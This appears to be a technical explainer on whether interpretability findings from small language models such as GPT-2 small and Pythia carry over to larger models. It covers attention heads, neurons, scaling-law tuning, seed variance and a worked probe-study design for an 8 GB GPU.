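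Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then take a prompt with shuffled answers, such as "hot: small, big: cold, fast:", replace the head's output with this average, and measure how much more probable "slow" becomes. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that many of the strongest of these heads in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J behave somewhat like induction heads, but some don't respond to repeated random text as an induction head would.

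Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including all four sizes of GPT-2. They ablated the strongest heads of each kind and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Because heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, they also repeated the test while leaving the top 2% of heads of the other kind intact.

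| Model size | Effect on few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70M | Ablating either kind does about the same damage |
| Above 1B | Ablating function-vector heads does much more damage; ablating induction heads does about as little as ablating random heads |

The gap widened as models grew. GPT-2 small is near the bottom of this size range, so results from it probably overstate how much induction heads matter for few-shot learning in a 7B model. Only ablation revealed the shift in relative importance between induction heads and function-vector heads. Both kinds exist at both ends of the range, induction scores were similar at every size, and function-vector scores had no clear trend.

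The way researchers measured learning explains most of the conflict with earlier work. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, ablating either kind had no more effect than ablating random heads. Someone who used this measure on GPT-2 small alone might conclude that neither kind matters.

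The way these heads develop during training may explain the shift. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but the researchers found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help a model learn the more powerful function-vector heads. This is a conjecture, because the study did not test whether function-vector heads still form when induction heads are removed during training.

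Heads with the same label can also do different things. In the circuit for names, induction heads help mark the position of the repeated name instead of predicting the token that followed it.

### Three heads or two

Differences between models of different sizes are hard to interpret unless we know how much models of the same size differ. He and colleagues measured this on the name task, using OpenAI's GPT-2 small and the five Stanford copies, all of which got at least 98.9% of prompts right.

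They paired prompts that differed only in which name was repeated, so that one called for "Mary" and the other for "John". They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last token with those heads' outputs on the other prompt. A swap counted as successful if the model preferred the other prompt's answer. For each model, they tested every combination of its 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of heads.

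| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% (layer.head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

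Switching the answer takes at least three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each copy. These sets are much smaller than the 26-head circuit because the circuit includes heads from every step. GPT-2 small's three heads are all S-inhibition heads in that circuit, so two very different methods give evidence that these heads matter.

The Stanford copies differ from GPT-2 small in more than the seed. They used a public imitation of OpenAI's training data and scaled attention slightly differently. In all five, the pair consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, while GPT-2 small's heads are in layers 7 and 8. The five copies therefore resemble one another more than they resemble the original, which suggests that the training recipe, as well as the seed, contributes to the contrast between three and two.

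The counts also depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 95% instead of 90%, GPT-2 small needs four heads, three of the copies still need two, and the other two need three. One copy's count went from two to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy stayed above 97%. The success rates are more informative than the counts, because a rise from 94.9% to 95.1% can alter the count without any real change in the model.

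Circuit size measured this way showed no clear trend in larger models. He and colleagues found that the name task needed three heads in a 360-million-parameter model and between two and seven in Qwen2.5-7B. For recalling a country's capital, the Qwen2.5 models needed three heads at 0.5B, two at 1.5B and three at 3B. This is consistent with the growing circuits that Tigges and colleagues found, since a task can involve more heads overall while a few of them are still enough to switch the answer. It also shows that some recent 7B models concentrate a task's answer in a handful of heads, although researchers couldn't find such heads for conflicting facts in Llama.

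Models of the same size can differ by one head, so a one-head difference between GPT-2 small and a single larger model is weak evidence that size caused it. Separating the effect of size from the effect of the seed requires several seeds at each size.

### Few neurons recur

Individual neurons vary even more than heads. Gurnee and colleagues recorded every neuron in the five Stanford copies of GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of text. They matched each neuron in one copy to the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most closely. With so many candidates, some correlation arises by chance, so they subtracted a baseline computed from random mixtures of neurons.

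For example, if a neuron's best matches had an average correlation of 0.8 and the baseline was 0.2, its excess correlation would be 0.6. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a cut-off they acknowledge is arbitrary. By this measure, 4.16% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 small, but just over 1% were in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia-160M.

The percentage falls mostly because GPT-2 medium has many more neurons that don't recur. GPT-2 small has about 1,530 universal neurons out of 36,864 (4.16%), and GPT-2 medium has a similar number, 1,253 out of 98,304. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but only about 460 universal ones, so the model family matters too.

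The universal neurons were usually easier to interpret than the rest. Some responded to a particular letter, others to medical text or to a comma just before the current token. They tended to be inactive most of the time and strongly active on a few inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons during training and found that over 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, so the model depends on them even though they are few.

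Models can learn the same properties despite these low percentages, because each can spread a property over a different combination of neurons. A linear map between two models can then match their hidden states well even when few neurons match one to one, as in the experiments that joined GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. A neuron's index and typical inputs are therefore poor guides to its counterpart in a larger model. Searching by the neuron's effect on the output works better, and researchers found entropy neurons this way in models up to LLaMA2 7B.

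## Designing a small-model study that supports a wider claim

If a probe on GPT-2 small reaches an AUROC of 0.70, then that model's hidden states contain some information about the property. The result doesn't show the same for GPT-2 medium, or even for a copy of GPT-2 small trained with another seed, since such copies can solve the same task with different attention heads. To support a wider claim, a researcher has to test more models. Testing other sizes, seeds and model families rules out a different mistake in each case.

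### Why two sizes are not enough

Suppose a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.60 in a model with 100 million parameters and 0.70 in one with 1 billion. The table shows three hypothetical patterns that fit both measurements exactly.

| Pattern | 100M | 300M | 1B | 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Jump at 500M, flat otherwise | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rise to a peak, then fall | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

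At 10 billion parameters, the three patterns differ by as much as 0.18. A third model at 300M would help identify the jump, but distinguishing the steady rise from the peak requires a model above 1B. All three patterns have appeared in probing studies: grammar probes improved gradually with size, probes for how items are paired jumped between 410M and 1B, and some deception probes improved up to 4B and then got worse.

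### How much tuning small models need

Researchers who train their own small models have another problem. The results depend heavily on hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured this by training about 3,800 models with 4 to 268 million parameters, choosing seven hyperparameters at random for each one. They took the best results from the models with 4 to 34 million parameters and fitted the usual scaling law for training loss:

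loss = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The law's predictions were then checked on larger models.

An accurate law required 256 hyperparameter settings per model size. With 4 settings, no law was visible; with 16, it was too noisy to estimate; and with 64, it was clear but imprecise. Other choices mattered less. For example, six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law.

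Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4M parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134M. Trying four random settings therefore gives a 73% chance of finding at least one this good at 134M, but only a 28% chance at 4M. Reaching 73% at 4M takes 16 settings.

This finding concerns training from scratch. When researchers probe released models, the developers have already chosen the training settings, often with a single final run per size, but those choices may still affect the results. If the smallest models in a family are further from their best settings than the larger ones, a trend with size will look steeper than it should. The probe also has settings, such as the penalty on large weights, and researchers should tune them equally thoroughly at every size.

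### Extrapolation magnifies small errors

Even well-tuned scaling laws become unreliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues could predict the loss of the 268M models, eight times the size of the largest models they had used to fit the law. But when they fitted the law to several independent samples of runs, the estimates of E varied widely, and at large sizes the prediction depends mostly on E.

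One study compared a transformer that normalises the input to each component, as GPT-2 does, with one that normalises after each component. The first design improved more with scale up to 134M parameters, the largest size tested. Predictions for larger models depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss. If they did, the first was predicted to stay ahead, but if each had its own, the second was predicted to overtake it eventually.

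For a straight-line trend, the effect of an error is easy to calculate. An error in the measurement at one size changes the prediction by that error times a weight:

weight of size j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / S

K is the number of sizes, u_j is the logarithm of size j, ū is the mean of the u_j, u* is the logarithm of the target size, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the u_j from ū. With models at 100M and 1B and a target of 10B, the weights are −1 and 2, so if the AUROC at 1B is 0.02 too high, the prediction is 0.04 too high.

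Adding two sizes between 100M and 1B lowers the largest weight only from 2 to 1.6. Extra sizes within the same range mainly help show the shape of the trend. Widening the range or measuring the largest models more accurately does more to make the prediction precise.

### Performance on tasks is less regular than loss

Training loss is unusually predictable. Performance on downstream tasks, the tests of ability that researchers give a model after training, is often harder to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). The earlier paper had proposed a law for average performance across tasks. Performance improved predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the others, it got worse,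 went up and down, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

The pattern could also depend on the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group's models improved smoothly while another group's went up and down. Both groups had trained models on some of the same collections of text, but their versions of the test had different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, one set of models seemed to show no trend because their losses were too similar, while a set with a wider range of losses did show a trend.

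These results are consistent with the scaling laws for loss, because a small model's loss can follow such a law while its score on a particular task does not. A probe's AUROC is more like a task score than a training loss, so researchers shouldn't assume that it changes smoothly with model size. It did in Wu and Wei's tests of safety probes, but researchers need to check this for each property.

### How many seeds

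Some apparent jumps in ability as models grow are partly due to chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with size, but a researcher with one run per size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

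A similar split appeared in a real language model when the researchers replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then trained the model further on news articles mixed with 10% exam questions. Across 80 such restarts, some models scored near 0% on the exam because they never learned the answer format, while the rest scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, all 80 scored around 25% or more. The restarts only imitate separate training runs, since they shared most of their starting weights.

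If 30% of training runs at some size learn an ability, the chance of missing it is 70% with one run, 17% with five, and 3% with ten. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that models of that size can't learn something.

Researchers with a small GPU can download models already trained from different seeds. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine new training runs at each of five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M in *PolyPythias*, which makes ten per size with the originals. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, gave similar results across seeds. Answers to individual multiple-choice questions were less stable, with agreement between seeds of only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A study may therefore need only a few seeds to support a claim about average probe performance, but it needs more to support a claim about which questions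 a model gets right.

Two of the ten 410M runs (seeds 3 and 4) had spikes in their training loss and unusual accuracy. A researcher who chose one run at random would have a one in five chance of picking one of these.

### Do small models rank things as large ones do?

Most of the direct evidence on whether rankings transfer comes from research on training data, because AI companies use small models to choose data for large ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. If a dataset gave a 57M model a low loss on some test, it usually did the same for the 760M model, although the small model had used 175 times less computation. (An appendix describes the small model as having 82 million parameters and using 85 times less.)

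The 40M models used 370 times less computation than the largest models but matched them well on four of the test sets. They matched less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both ask factual questions. Agreement on individual examples was high for most examples in HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending, but lower in SQuAD.

On HellaSwag, the losses of small models tracked those of the 760M model even when the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. Accuracy alone can miss a useful signal in a weak model, so a study of GPT-2 small should also record probabilities or losses.

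*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often experiments on small models identify the better of two training datasets for a larger model. The study trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets. The ranking at 150M, close to the size of GPT-2 small, agreed with the ranking at 1B for about 80% of dataset pairs. Eight methods of fitting trends across several sizes gave no better decisions for the same amount of computation. This supports using a single small size when computation is limited, but about one choice in five was wrong, and the target model was only about seven times larger.

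Dataset rankings can also depend on the training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on a web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. The original dataset performed better at one ordinary learning rate, and the stricter version performed better at a slightly higher one. Across 23 datasets, rankings from small models at standard learning rates had a correlation below 0.75 with rankings from GPT-2 large, which the researchers had tuned separately for each dataset. Training the small models at much lower learning rates raised the correlation above 0.92.

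These studies rank datasets, not uncertainty scores or probes, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to those methods. But rankings of scores and probes can also depend on the settings used. If a researcher compares a carefully tuned probe with an untuned alternative, the ranking may reflect the tuning more than the methods.

The model family can also matter. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 and another small model, SmolLM2, on text generated by the previous round's model. They compared four random sampling methods for generating that text. After nine rounds, sampling directly from the model's probabilities gave the worst perplexity of the four for GPT-2 (58.6, where lower is better) but the best for SmolLM2 (14.8). Testing only GPT-2 would therefore have led to the wrong choice of method for SmolLM2.

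### A complete design for an 8 GB card

The design below tests whether a linear probe can distinguish a model's correct next-token predictions from its incorrect ones better than the model's confidence can (the probability it gives to its top token). The question suits small models because every token of ordinary text provides a label, so even a weak model gets many predictions right.

1. **Main family.** Use Pythia at 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B and 1.4B. These models share their training data and tokenizer.
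2. **Second family.** Use all four sizes of GPT-2. They differ from Pythia in their training data and in how they represent position.
3. **Seeds.** Use all ten runs at each of the three smallest Pythia sizes, along with the five Stanford copies of GPT-2 small. Use one run at each larger size.
4. **Labels.** Run every model on the same web pages, all published after the models' training data ended. For each model, collect 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong predictions. Divide them into training, validation and test sets by page, so that no page appears in two sets.
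5. **Depth.** Probe each model about two thirds of the way through, which is layer 4 of 6 in Pythia-70M, 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small and 16 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. Report the best layer on the validation data too, and try the same penalties for every model.
6. **Controls.** Train one probe on shuffled labels and another on the current token's embedding alone, because some tokens are much easier to continue than others.
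7. **Prediction.** Fit the trend, then publish a prediction for Pythia-6.9B with a date on it.
8. **Test.** Only then run Pythia-6.9B in 4-bit, which fits on the card. Run Pythia-1.4B in both 4-bit and 16-bit as well, to see how much quantization alone changes the result.

The main measure is the probe's advantage, which is its AUROC minus that of the model's confidence on the same tokens. The probe's AUROC alone would be harder to interpret, because a larger model gets the easy tokens right and its remaining mistakes may be harder for any method to detect.

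The held-back model should come from the main family. If the test used Qwen2.5-7B instead and the prediction failed, the researcher couldn't tell whether the trend had ended or Qwen was different. Qwen2.5-7B is still worth adding afterwards as a check on a more recent model.

### Working out the prediction

Suppose the probe's advantage falls as the five Pythia models get larger, from 0.060 to 0.050, 0.040, 0.030 and 0.028. For a 6.9B-parameter target, the formula gives these sizes weights of −0.58, −0.19, 0.26, 0.68 and 0.83, so the predicted advantage is 0.010.

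The seeds show how far to trust this number. If the advantage typically varies by 0.01 from one seed to another, the average of ten runs varies by only about 0.003, but the single runs at 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B each vary by the full 0.01. Combining these errors gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.04. (This assumes that the trend is a straight line and that large models vary between seeds as much as small ones do, which the design can't check.)

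The study can therefore predict that the probe's advantage at 6.9B will be below 0.04. A result of 0.06 would show that the trend had not continued. But the interval includes zero, so the study can't predict whether the probe will still beat the model's confidence. More seeds at 70M would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the single runs at the larger sizes.

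### What each step supports

The steps support different kinds of transfer, and two kinds need extra experiments.

| Evidence | Kind of transfer | Wording it could support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small alone | None | "In GPT-2 small, the probe beat the model's confidence." |
| Several seeds at one size | None, but the result is not an accident of one run | "The probe beat confidence in all six GPT-2 small models." |
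| All sizes in both families | Existence and ranking of methods, within the sizes tested | "The probe beat confidence in every model tested, from 70M to 1.5B, in two families." |
| The trend and the 6.9B test | Size of effect | "The advantage shrank with size in Pythia, and the 6.9B result fell within the interval published beforehand." |
| Ablations at several sizes | Mechanism | "Removing the probe's direction changed confidence more than removing random directions, at both 160M and 1.4B." |
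| A probe carried between models with an affine map | Reuse of a tool | "A probe from the 410M model kept most of its advantage in the 1.4B model." |

The 6.9B test also extends the claims about existence and ranking, but only to one larger model. Even the ablation result would show only that the direction affects confidence at both sizes; the two models could still compute confidence in different ways.

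A failed prediction is worth publishing in equally specific words, such as "The advantage shrank from 70M to 1.4B, but this trend did not continue at 6.9B." If confidence outperforms the probe in the larger model, the result could mean that the ranking reversed somewhere between 1.4B and 6.9B, or that quantization or the seed affected the result. Running the 6.9B model in 16-bit on a rented GPU would test the effect of quantization. The claim "Language models know when they are wrong" would be too broad whatever the outcome, because the study covers only next-token predictions by older base models from two families.
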